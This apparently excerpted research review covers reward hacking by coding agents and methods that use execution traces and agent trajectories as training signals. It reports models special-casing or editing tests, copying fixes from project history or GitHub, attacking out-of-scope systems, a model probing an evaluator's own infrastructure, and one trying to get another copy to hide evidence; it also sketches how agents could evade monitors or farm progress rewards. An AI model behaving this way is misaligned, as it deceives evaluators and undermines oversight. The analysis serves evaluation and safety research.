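In all 12 cases where the demo didn't use the library's version, disabling that version changed nothing. In Voas's terms, the tests never executed that code, so they could not have exposed any fault in it. A coverage report on the library should also show that the code never ran, if someone checks it as well as the test score.

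Ma and colleagues see this as a failure to check the work as a user would. They don't consider it cheating, because a correct library would pass every test and the agents could not read the test code. Claude Opus 4.7's demos bypassed the library in two of three attempts under a looser prompt, and in none when the prompt said that the tests were an aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library under both prompts, in every attempt where it ran the tests. The study covered one task with three attempts per condition, so it shows that this can happen in widely used products, but not how often.

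### How much the reading of a trajectory can change a score

When an evaluator finds cheating in a trajectory, it has to decide how to score that run, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

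METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate of the time horizon depends on what happens to those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
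| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way evaluators count cheating runs can change whether tasks fall within a model's time horizon, even when the model's behavior is the same. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate is 40%, and the tasks lie beyond its horizon. If they count as successes, the rate is 70%, and if the evaluator leaves them out, it is four of seven, or 57%. Both of these rates put the tasks within its horizon.

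None of the three ways to score a cheating run is clearly right. Counting it as a failure gives a useful lower estimate, but assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Jain's figures suggest this is often wrong, at least for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, where the model could apparently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for getting around the test. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

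METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Cheating in security tests and in ordinary use

Models also try to cheat outside coding benchmarks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports on its tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of text, while following rules about what it may attack. A monitor read each trajectory, including the model's reasoning, and flagged actions that broke those rules. AISI tested five models with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's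 *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. Zhong and colleagues had found that stronger models generally cheated more, but AISI saw no clear trend with capability. It suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

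The AISI figures count attempts to cheat, not successes, and are probably too low because the monitor can miss some attempts. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing capability results, and they know of no case where cheating went undetected in those results.

AISI set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve, like the tasks in ImpossibleBench. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

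These findings all come from evaluations, and some of them probably matter less in ordinary use. When a developer asks an agent to fix a new bug, the project history usually contains no later fix to copy. The developer may also want the agent to look at how other people solved a similar problem. Editing or special-casing tests is more likely to carry over to ordinary use, because developers often keep tests where the agent can change them. Zhong and colleagues mention a developer who complained that an AI assistant had deleted a test file when its tests failed.

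METR reports that OpenAI monitored its own staff's everyday use of GPT-5.6 Sol and shared some of the incidents it found, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR does not say how many incidents there were or how much use they came from, so we can't calculate a rate.

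## How can a program's intermediate states be used as a training signal?

Training on test results alone gives every token in a program the same credit or blame. Execution traces contain more detail, and some researchers use them to decide which part of a failed program to penalise. Others turn traces into questions, such as what value a variable will have after a certain line, and reward the model for answering correctly. Penalising the right line should directly improve the code a model writes. Answering questions about code is a separate skill, and it isn't clear that learning it makes a model better at writing code.

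### Leaving out code that never ran

Lines that no test reaches have no effect on the test result. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a test input runs only 75% of a correct solution. Ordinary training would still use that result to update the model on the other 25%. StepCoder records which code runs and masks all other tokens, which leaves them out of the update.

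They combined masking with a curriculum. At first the model is given most of a correct solution and writes only the ending, and it is given less as it improves. On the team's own set of programming problems, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 31.7%. Masking alone raised this to 34.6%, the curriculum alone to 35.5%, and both together to 36.1%. Masking therefore added 2.9 points by itself but only 0.6 on top of the curriculum.

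Masking can't help with the faulty marks function, which leaves the first mark out of the total. All three lines run on every call, so there is nothing to mask, and the two correct lines receive the same penalty as the faulty one.

### Finding the first wrong value

In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) present EGCA, a method meant to find the line where a program went wrong. (GRPO is the usual name for the training method described earlier, which compares several attempts at the same problem.) EGCA needs a correct solution, called the reference, to every training problem. It runs the reference to get the values a correct program produces, rather than training the model to copy it.

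Before training, another language model reads each reference and writes rules about how a solution should be built, such as which data structures it may use. EGCA adds these rules to the prompt. An attempt's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, or 0 if it breaks a rule, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's mean. EGCA then sorts the attempts into four categories:

| Category | What happened | Share of attempts | Tokens that get the credit or blame |
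|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The code did not compile, or it crashed | 8% | Those where the error occurred |
| Constraint | The code broke a rule or had a very different structure from the reference | 12% | All |
| Correct | The code passed every test | 45% | All |
| Logic | The code ran but failed a test | 35% | Those where its values first differ from the reference's |

For a logic error, EGCA runs both the attempt and the reference on the first test that the attempt failed. It records the variables after each block of code (an average program has about 12) and looks for the earliest block where the two runs differ.

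Suppose the tests for the marks function use the lists [10, 20, 30], [90, 80, 70], [60, 60, 60] and [100, 50, 40]. The faulty version passes only the first, so its reward is 0.25. It first fails on [90, 80, 70], where the earliest difference between the two runs is the total in line 1, which is 150 instead of 240. The mean and the result are also wrong, but only because lines 2 and 3 use that total. EGCA chooses the earliest difference, so it correctly attributes the error to line 1.

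If the other three attempts score 1, 1 and 0.75, the group's mean is 0.75 and the faulty version has an advantage of −0.5. Say the program has 60 tokens, 12 of them in the faulty line. The penalties are then:

- Ordinary GRPO: −0.5 / 60 ≈ −0.008 for each of the 60 tokens
- EGCA: −0.5 / 12 ≈ −0.042 for each of the 12 tokens in the faulty line, and 0 for the other 48

The total is −0.5 either way, but EGCA makes the penalty on the faulty line five times as strong and removes it from the correct lines.

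In practice, two programs rarely have the same variables and number of lines, so EGCA uses a language model, called the debugger, to match up the two traces and pick out the faulty part. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the debugger picks correctly.

EGCA also relies on the tests to detect the fault. If the only test used [90, 80, 100], the faulty function would pass, and all its tokens would share the credit. The trace would contain the wrong total, but EGCA checks the trace for wrong values only when the output is wrong.

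### How much EGCA helps

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and tested it on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. To check whether the choice of line matters, they also trained versions that put the blame somewhere else:

| Where the blame goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First difference (EGCA) | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
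| A random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| The whole program (ordinary GRPO) | 79.0% | 67.4% |

EGCA took 18% longer to train than ordinary GRPO. The gain of 3.1 points on HumanEval means it solved about five more of the benchmark's 164 problems. The paper gives one score per method and no margin of error, and a difference this small could partly be luck.

Still, the HumanEval results fall in the order the theory predicts. In the marks function, the last difference is in line 3, which is correct, so blaming it should help less. The random version is a control because it differs from EGCA only in where it assigns blame. It did about as well as ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the rules in the prompt contributed little.

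EGCA might also work by transferring the debugger's coding skill to the model. Kumar and colleagues argue against this because a model trained with a small debugger scored 78.9% on HumanEval, while the debugger itself scored only 70.7%. But the model already scored 78.6% before training, and EGCA with the small debugger did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on both benchmarks. The test therefore mostly shows that EGCA needs a good debugger.

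Two other controls are more convincing evidence that EGCA's benefit does not come from the teacher model's coding knowledge, because both drew on that knowledge and neither helped. Training the model directly on code written by the teacher lowered its HumanEval score to 60.9%. Having the teacher grade the model's attempts instead resulted in a score of 76.3%.

The paper also reports that masking scored 78.7% on HumanEval and 67.0% on MBPP, well below EGCA. Dou and colleagues published the same scores for masking and the curriculum together, so these scores may not come from a separate test of masking.

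### When the faulty program is the best in its group

So far the faulty program has scored below its group's mean. But on a hard problem, a partly correct program can have the highest score in its group, and EGCA's formula then has a strange effect.

Suppose the other three attempts at the marks function crash and score 0. The faulty version still scores 0.25, but the mean is now 0.0625, so its advantage is +0.1875. This version ran and failed a test, so EGCA classes it as a logic error and puts the whole advantage on the faulty line. Each of that line's 12 tokens gets about +0.016, and the correct lines get nothing. Training then makes the model more likely to write the incorrect `sum(marks[1:])`.

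Ordinary GRPO would also reward the mistake, but by only about +0.003 per token, the same as for the correct lines. A faulty program can get a positive reward whenever no attempt in the group passes every test but some do better than others.

The paper's appendix does not resolve the problem. It applies the same rule to every logic error, whether the advantage is positive or negative, and discusses only a case where it is negative. In that example, a function meant to find the longest strictly increasing sequence in a list uses "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", and EGCA penalises that comparison.

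Kumar and colleagues do not report how often a logic error has a positive advantage. The overall gain suggests the harm is limited, at least for a model that gets 45% of its training attempts right. The harm would probably be greater for a weaker model or harder problems. An easy fix would be to target the faulty line only when the advantage is negative, and to spread positive credit over the whole program as ordinary GRPO does.

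### The need for a reference solution

Comparing a program with a reference works best when both solve the problem in the same way. If the rules taken from the reference require a mean, EGCA gives a reward of 0 to the correct version of the marks function that compares the total with 60 times the number of marks instead of computing a mean. Training can then steer the model away from that correct solution.

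EGCA's check on overall structure does less harm than its rules. A correct program that fails only this check keeps its reward, and the formula spreads its advantage over all its tokens, as it does for any other correct program. Kumar and colleagues say that EGCA rarely seems to exclude correct programs, but they give no figure. They suggest skipping the rules for any program that passes every test, which would prevent these exclusions as long as the tests are good.

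It is less clear how to use intermediate states for training without a reference solution. Programming contests usually have published solutions, but new features don't, and Kumar and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks to future work. StepCoder's curriculum also needs a correct solution, because it gives the model parts of one, but its masking needs only the tests and a record of which lines ran.

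### Asking the model what a program does

Running a program shows what it actually does, even if the program is wrong. Questions about its behaviour can therefore be answered reliably without a reference that shows what it should do.

In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) collect during training the model's own programs that ran but failed their tests. They then show the model one of these programs with an input and ask for the final value of each variable. The reward is the fraction of variables it gets right.

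For the faulty marks function and the list [90, 80, 70], the correct answers are 150 for the total and 50 for the mean. A model that computes what the code was meant to return would answer 240 and 80, and get a reward of 0. A model that omits the mark the function skips, but divides by 2 instead of 3, would answer 150 and 75, and get a reward of 0.5.

These questions make up 40% of each training batch, and the rest are ordinary coding problems with tests. Jiang and colleagues ask only for final values because a loop can change a variable thousands of times. Results got worse when they included programs that had passed their tests, when they prepared all the questions before training, and when they asked only for the program's output. This last result suggests that the model learns something from the values inside a program that it does not learn from the output alone.

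Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, ask about individual steps. The model gets a program and an input, predicts the output, and answers up to ten questions about the trace, such as which line runs next or what value and type a variable has. They call the result a white-box reward, because it depends on what happens inside the program:

R = 2 × [(1 − α) × output + α × steps]

Here "output" is 1 if the model predicts the right output and 0 otherwise, and "steps" is the fraction of questions the model answers correctly. The team set α to 0.5, so the reward is the sum of the two. A model that predicts the right output but answers six of ten questions correctly gets 1.6 out of 2.

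A language model wrote the programs for this purpose, and they average about ten lines. The team kept only those whose output the untrained model predicted correctly in at most three of ten tries. After this stage, the model trains on ordinary coding problems, where its reward is the fraction of tests it passes.

The model improved mostly on the kind of prediction it was rewarded for. A model trained only to predict inputs and outputs was 51.4% accurate at predicting the next line and 67.2% accurate at predicting variable values. Rewards for predicting the next line raised these figures to 74.7% and 68.8%, while rewards for predicting values raised them to 54.6% and 75.7%. The limited transfer between these two skills is a reason to doubt that either will transfer to writing code.

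Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, have a language model insert print statements into each program, outside any loops. The model in training has to predict every printed line in order before it gives a final answer. Training compares each prediction with what other attempts predicted for the same line. A correct prediction also earns a bonus that depends on what follows:

bonus = 1 + (fraction of later printed lines that are correct)

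Wrong predictions earn no bonus, and a correct last line earns 1. If the marks function prints its total, mean and result, and the model gets only the mean wrong, the bonuses are 1.5, 0 and 1. The method adds 0.3 times each bonus to that line's advantage. This is meant to give more credit to a correct value when the model goes on to use it correctly.

Wang and colleagues found that a model can predict a program's output much more accurately than the intermediate values that lead to it. CodeReasoner, an earlier model trained to predict outputs and inputs, correctly predicted the output for 85.6% of the programs in one benchmark but only 63.5% of the intermediate values. StepCodeReasoner correctly predicted 91.6% of the outputs and 80.7% of the intermediate values.

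The paper's appendix includes a right answer reached through flawed reasoning, a problem the paper claims its approach effectively eliminates. The model gets three of six printed lines wrong, including the function's return value, but still gives the correct final answer and earns a reward of 1.48 out of 2. A model that predicted all six lines correctly but gave a wrong final answer would earn about 1.

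Running the program gives much more reliable rewards than asking a language model to grade each step. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged predicted values, it was right only 72.6% of the time.

StepCodeReasoner's advantage also seems to depend on writing down intermediate values. Without the print statements, its average accuracy on the same benchmark, which also tests input prediction, fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. The paper presents the lower figure as evidence that the model has learned to follow programs in general. But CodeReasoner scored 86.0% with no rewards for intermediate values, so this test shows no benefit from those rewards once the print statements are removed.

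### Does predicting states help a model write code?

All of these methods make models better at predicting what code does. Whether they also make models better at writing code is a separate question, and the results are mixed. The scores below come from different benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Comparison | Predicting what code does | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner and the model it started from | 60.8% → 78.5% | 57.8% → 57.7% |
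| CodeRL+ and training on tests alone | 66.0% → 85.0% | 60.9% → 63.7% |
| ExecVerify with step questions and without them | 76.3% → 80.8% | 54.9% → 57.1% |
| StepCodeReasoner and CodeReasoner | 86.0% → 91.1% | 62.6% → 64.8% |

Getting better at predicting a program's output doesn't necessarily make a model better at writing code. The clearest sign of this is CodeReasoner, which improved by almost 18 points at predicting outputs in tests by Jiang and colleagues but got no better at writing code.

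ExecVerify provides the best evidence that intermediate states help. Tang and colleagues used the same collection of programs to train two models, one to predict only inputs and outputs and the other to also answer questions about individual execution steps. Both models then had the same training on coding problems, and the one trained on step questions scored 2.2 points higher at writing code. Training on coding problems alone gave 53.9%, and ExecVerify's full training raised that by 3.2 points, so most of the gain came from the step questions.

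The gain was 5 points on easy contest problems and 3.3 on MBPP, but there was no improvement on HumanEval or on the full version of BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks call many software libraries. The training programs rarely used libraries, which may explain the BigCodeBench result.

CodeRL+ helped some models far more than others. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, had an average coding score of 30.9% after training on tests alone and 42.1% with CodeRL+. But training on tests alone had lowered Llama's HumanEval score by 9 points, so part of CodeRL+'s advantage may be that it makes training more stable, whatever the model learns about variables. For the model in the table, where training on tests alone worked, the gain was 2.8 points.

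StepCodeReasoner scores only 1.4 points higher than the model it started from, which scored 63.4%, though it gained those points without any training on coding problems. The paper does not report how well a version trained only on final answers writes code, so the gain may not come from the intermediate values.

A model would plausibly write better code if it could keep track of the variables as it wrote. To look for signs of this tracking, Jiang and colleagues fitted linear formulas that estimate a variable's value from the model's internal activations. The estimates were more accurate after CodeRL+ than after training on tests alone. The activations therefore contain more information about the values after CodeRL+, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes code.

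Training on intermediate states seems to help a little, mostly when the model also practises writing code. It isn't clear whether traces are more useful for finding the code that caused a failure or for asking the model questions. In the one direct comparison, by Kumar and colleagues, EGCA scored 82.1% on HumanEval and CodeRL+ scored 81.6%, a difference of about one problem. EGCA led by 1.5 points on MBPP.

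All the results on writing code come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, tested mainly on short, self-contained problems. A coding agent works on projects with many files, and much of what it does never appears in a program's variables. Wang and colleagues note that their print statements don't capture a program's file operations or network calls.

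## How can an agent's actions be used as a training signal?

The models in the last section wrote short programs in one go, but an agent that repairs a real project works through a long series of searches, file reads, edits and test runs. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that took about 80 to 120 turns on average for each issue. A single pass or fail at the end still gives all those actions the same credit.

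*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also gives an agent no reason to be brief, because a passing run earns the same reward however long it is. The figures from Cui and colleagues fit this. After ordinary training on test results, their model solved more issues from SWE-bench Verified (58.2%, up from 53.6%), but its average run grew from 80 turns to 114.

Discarding long runs also wastes a lot of compute. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran eight attempts at each task and discarded 34.3% of these groups because all eight attempts had earned the same reward. They rewarded the fraction of tests passed, which should have produced fewer ties than a plain pass or fail.

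The trajectory offers two obvious remedies. A developer can reward an agent for progress along the way, or penalise it for suspect behaviour.

### Rewarding progress

SWE-MILE gives each moment of a run a two-part score, called a potential, and rewards each action according to how much it changes that score.

The first part, the navigation potential, measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. The relevant files are usually the ones changed in the developers' fix. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The potential is the average over all relevant files. Each file keeps its highest value, so reading it again adds nothing. A failed read also adds nothing, because the score depends on what the agent saw, not on the command it typed.

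The second part, the verification potential, comes from the tests. A few target tests fail at the start and should pass after the fix. Many other tests already pass and should keep passing. If p is the share of target tests that now pass, and b is the share of the other tests that the agent has broken, the verification potential is

V = p − 0.1 (if any test is broken) − 0.5 × b

Suppose an edit fixes two of four target tests but breaks 5 of 100 others. Then p is 0.5 and b is 0.05, so

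V = 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375

The fixed penalty of 0.1 is there because a project often has ten or a hundred times more working tests than target tests. Without the penalty, one broken test would barely change the score.

The full potential is 0.05 times the navigation part plus 0.2 times the verification part. If V was 0 before the edit, the edit earns 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075.

A useful action often pays off only later, so each action also gets a share of the rewards that follow:

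credit = own reward + 0.2 × (0.9 × next reward + 0.81 × the one after that + …)

Here is a short run on a task with two relevant files, including the edit above:

| Step | Action | Potential afterwards | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search lists both relevant files | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 2 | Read the first file | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Fix two target tests, break five others | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
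| 4 | Repair the five | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| 5 | Read the first file again | 0.130 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 6 | Fix the other two target tests | 0.230 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Reading the file in step 2 gets more credit from the later fixes than from its own reward, which makes sense because the agent probably needed to read it. But the unnecessary second reading in step 5 also gets some credit, only because it came just before a fix.

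SWE-MILE then adds each action's credit to an advantage based on the final test result. This advantage is the run's result (1 or 0) minus the average result of the other attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, it is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 for a passing run and 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27 for a failing one. In the run above, the last fix gets a total of 0.90 and the pointless reading gets 0.82. Most of each total still comes from the final result, and the progress rewards add only small differences between actions.

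When Cui and colleagues train a model to repair issues, they discard any group of attempts at the same task that all pass or all fail, so the actions in that group provide no training signal. They may try the task again later. A failing run that found the right file gets credit for it only if another attempt in its group passed.

### Running the tests after every edit

To calculate the verification potential, the training system has to run the tests each time the agent changes the project. SWE-MILE does this in a second copy of the project, called a shadow sandbox. The harness takes a fingerprint of the files before and after each action. If the files have changed, the shadow sandbox repeats the action and runs the tests while the agent keeps working in the original.

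This happened about four times per run across 9,600 runs. Repeating the action and running the tests took about 9 seconds each time, but most of that overlapped with the model's work, so the average run took only about 2 seconds longer.

This works because the same edits to the same files nearly always give the same result. It would be less reliable for an agent that works on live websites, which can change before an action is repeated.

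Getting test results before the agent finishes is also harder when it builds a whole project from a written specification. One round of tests took about five minutes in this setting, so Cui and colleagues used four shadow sandboxes per run. Even so, only 35% of runs had all their test results by the time the agent finished. Tests for the remaining runs finished while other runs were still going.

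### How much the progress rewards help

To find out which parts matter, Cui and colleagues trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model with one part removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per run (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |
| No navigation potential | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
| No credit from later steps | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94 |
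| No verification potential | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
| No progress rewards at all | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |

The progress rewards added 4.4 points on one benchmark and 4.6 on the other, and they kept the runs from getting longer. The verification potential matters more than the navigation potential, which helps because the verification potential doesn't depend on the developers' choice of files being the only good one. An agent that fixes the issue in a different file can lose some navigation reward, but that reward is at most 0.05.

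A larger model trained to build whole projects also did better with progress rewards. It scored 33.1% on one benchmark, compared with 28.0% with ordinary training, and 54.7% on another, compared with 51.3%.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Cui and colleagues tested each model every five training steps and reported its best score, which inflates the results of every method, especially one whose scores fluctuate. The two versions compared in the last row of the table also differ in more than progress rewards. If a run passed but hit the limit on turns or text, the version without progress rewards gave it a fixed reward of 0.6, while full SWE-MILE gave it less the longer it had continued after fixing everything. This may explain some of the difference in length.

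Scores rose and then fell as the team increased the weight on either potential, and too much weight on the tests did the most harm. The team suspects that strong progress rewards discourage the agent from exploring.

### Can an agent earn credit by breaking things and repairing them?

A well-known problem with rewarding progress is that an agent can collect the reward repeatedly without making any overall progress. In an early experiment, a simulated agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap. A coding agent could similarly break a test and then repair it for credit.

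Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced known failures in reward design to rewards that don't come from a potential. The safe form, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* give it, is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where F is the added reward, Φ is the potential, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, the rewards around any loop add up to zero, because every gain in potential cancels a loss elsewhere in the loop. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other kind of added reward can promise this in every environment.

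Cui and colleagues took their idea from this work and claim that differences in potential "naturally prevent reward hacking". Their basic reward has the safe form. If the agent breaks something and lowers the potential by d, it loses d and gets it back when it repairs the damage.

But the credit from later steps spoils the exact cancellation. Suppose the agent makes the repair on the very next step. The breaking step then gets a share of the repair's reward:

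−d + 0.2 × 0.9 × d = −0.82d

The repair gets the full +d, so the two steps together come out 0.18d ahead. Earlier steps lose a little, because the loss is one step closer to them than the gain. If the break happens at step t, the credit over the whole run adds up to

0.18 × 0.9^(t − 1) × d

This is always positive but shrinks quickly, from 0.18d if the agent breaks something on its first step to about 0.02d if it does so on its twentieth.

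That small surplus probably doesn't matter. Training applies each step's credit to that step, so −0.82d makes the model less likely to break anything. The design discourages the trick but lacks the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved.

This can penalize honest work. An agent that renames a function may break a dozen tests until its next edit updates the code that calls the function. If each step's credit included all later rewards in full, the repair would cancel the penalty for the renaming. SWE-MILE doesn't count later rewards in full, so the renaming keeps 82% of its penalty, even if it was the best way to do the job.

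There is a bigger gap in the version for whole projects. Here the potential is simply the number of passing tests, and the reward is 0.1 times the change in that number. To keep one edit from swamping the others, Cui and colleagues count a loss of more than 6 tests as 6 and a gain of more than 3 as 3. Suppose an edit breaks 30 tests and ten later edits repair three each:

- Breaking 30 tests: −6 × 0.1 = −0.6
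- Ten repairs of 3 tests: 10 × 3 × 0.1 = +3.0

The agent gains 2.4, and the project returns to its original state. The same limit also affects honest agents, since fixing 30 tests in one edit earns 0.3 and fixing them in ten edits earns 3.0. The training system merges some consecutive edits to the same files and divides their net change among them. This would probably block the simplest version of the trick, but an agent could still spread its repairs over several files.

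In practice, a model may never discover this. Cui and colleagues argue from the formula that their rewards prevent gaming, but don't report testing for it.

A more ordinary risk is that the agent writes code that special-cases a target test. This raises the potential as much as a real fix does, because the potential measures test results. The harness reverses any edit to the protected tests and penalises the agent for trying, but this doesn't prevent special-casing in the program's own code. Special-casing is harder here than in ImpossibleBench because the agent's instructions don't include the target tests.

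### Penalising suspect behaviour

Progress rewards depend on what the agent achieved, but a developer may also care how the agent achieved it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used an automated review to look for seven kinds of suspect behaviour in the training runs of its Qwen-Turbo model. The team had already removed later versions from the project histories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

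| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fetching the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Basing changes on how the grading works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Writing code to fit the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
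| Changing the test configuration | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Runs that fetched the solution passed most often. In one of them, the agent worked out which change on GitHub had fixed the issue and requested a copy of it. These runs were rare and account for only about 5% of all passes (0.043 × 72.3 ≈ 3.1 points out of 60).

The five behaviours at the bottom of the table have below-average pass rates. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that its precautions made the behaviours less effective. That may be right, but the rates could also be low because agents resort to these behaviours when they are stuck on hard tasks. A run that changes the tests could have a 41% chance of passing where an honest attempt would have 20%. Training compares attempts at the same task, so the useful comparison would be between runs with and without the behaviour on each task, which the table doesn't include.

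The team then added a monitor to the training. It checks the record of each run, including commands, network requests, opened and edited files, and the final patch, against a list of suspicious patterns. One pattern might be opening the page of the original fix. When a run matches a pattern, training penalizes the tokens involved.

The model can find new shortcuts as it improves, so a fixed list of them would soon be out of date. After each stretch of training, the team samples recent runs, favouring those that passed or set off the monitor. An AI reviewer checks these runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the list before training continues.

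### What counts as a clean pass

The Qwen team calls a pass "hacked" if the monitor flagged the run and "clean" if it did not. The totals below are the sums of the two:

| Benchmark | Clean passes (without → with monitor) | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
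| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The model's average pass rate fell by almost 8 points with the monitor, so someone who saw only the test results would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while the share of clean passes collapsed.

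The clean pass rate rose by about 20 points while the hacked pass rate fell by 28 points. If the monitor's labels are right, the model could apparently solve about 70% of the previously hacked tasks honestly once cheating was no longer rewarded. Jain's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a similar estimate of roughly three quarters for tasks whose answers the model had looked up.

But the same monitor that penalised the model also determined which passes counted as clean. If the model learned a shortcut that matched none of the monitor's patterns, a pass that used it would count as clean. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% therefore shows that the model almost stopped using shortcuts the monitor could detect, but doesn't establish that it stopped cheating. A later section discusses whether this kind of training teaches a model to hide its cheating.

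The drop in total passes is some evidence that the change was real. If the model had swapped visible shortcuts for hidden ones that worked equally well, its pass rate should have stayed near 68.8%. It could still have given up some shortcuts and hidden others.

People could independently review a random sample of the clean passes and count the shortcuts that the monitor missed. A second monitor, not used in training, could check more passes, though it might miss some of the same shortcuts. The team could also rerun the benchmarks with the network closed, as Cursor did. If nearly all the clean passes are genuine, the score should stay close to 61%. A sharp fall would suggest that the model was still finding answers online.

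A check of the monitor should also cover false alarms. Looking up a library's documentation can resemble searching for the fix, and if the monitor flags both, training on its output would teach the model to avoid ordinary research.

### Asking a language model to score the run

The Qwen monitor looks for bad behaviour, and SWE-MILE counts files and tests. Other researchers ask a language model for an overall judgment of how well the agent worked. (The Qwen team does this too for web pages, with a judge that also tries them out in a browser.)

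In SWE-TRACE, a language model first writes a list of criteria for each task, known as a rubric. It might name the function that needs changing, or say that the agent should not keep rerunning tests without making an edit. A second model then gives the finished run a score s between 0 and 1. The reward also depends on the tests:

- If the run fails: (1 − γ) × s
- If the run passes: γ + (1 − γ) × s

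Here γ is a fixed number between 0.5 and 1, unrelated to the γ in the formula for potentials. If it is 0.7, a failing run receives at most 0.3 and a passing run at least 0.7. A failing run can therefore never beat a passing one, however tidy it is. This is true even if the failing run was honest and the passing run cheated, however low the cheating run's score.

Unlike SWE-MILE, this method can learn from groups where every attempt failed. Suppose four failing runs get scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Han and colleagues use the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82 for any value of γ. When one run in four passed and training used only test results, the passing run's advantage was +1.73. The failing run that the judge scored highest is therefore reinforced almost as strongly as a run that passed. This is useful if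 that run came closest to succeeding, and harmful if the judge scored it highest by mistake.

SWE-TRACE calls its scoring model a process reward model, which usually means a model that scores each step. During training, however, the model gives the whole run one score, so it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. It scores individual steps only after training, to help the agent choose its next action.

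Yao and colleagues run no tests during training. Instead, they stop each agent run after 40 steps and have a language model judge how promising it looks. The criteria come from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which compared earlier runs whose test results were known.

All three papers compare their method with training on test results alone. The figures are for SWE-bench Verified, but the models and training data differ, so only the two scores in each row are comparable:

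| Method | Model size | Tests alone | With the added or replaced signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-MILE | 9 billion | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| SWE-TRACE | 30 billion | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Early prediction | 9 billion | 49.7% | 51.6% |

Cui and colleagues also trained their own model with a version of SWE-TRACE. It scored 60.5%, between the scores for ordinary training and SWE-MILE. They had to rebuild SWE-TRACE from the description in its paper and used a different model as the judge, so the original might have done better.

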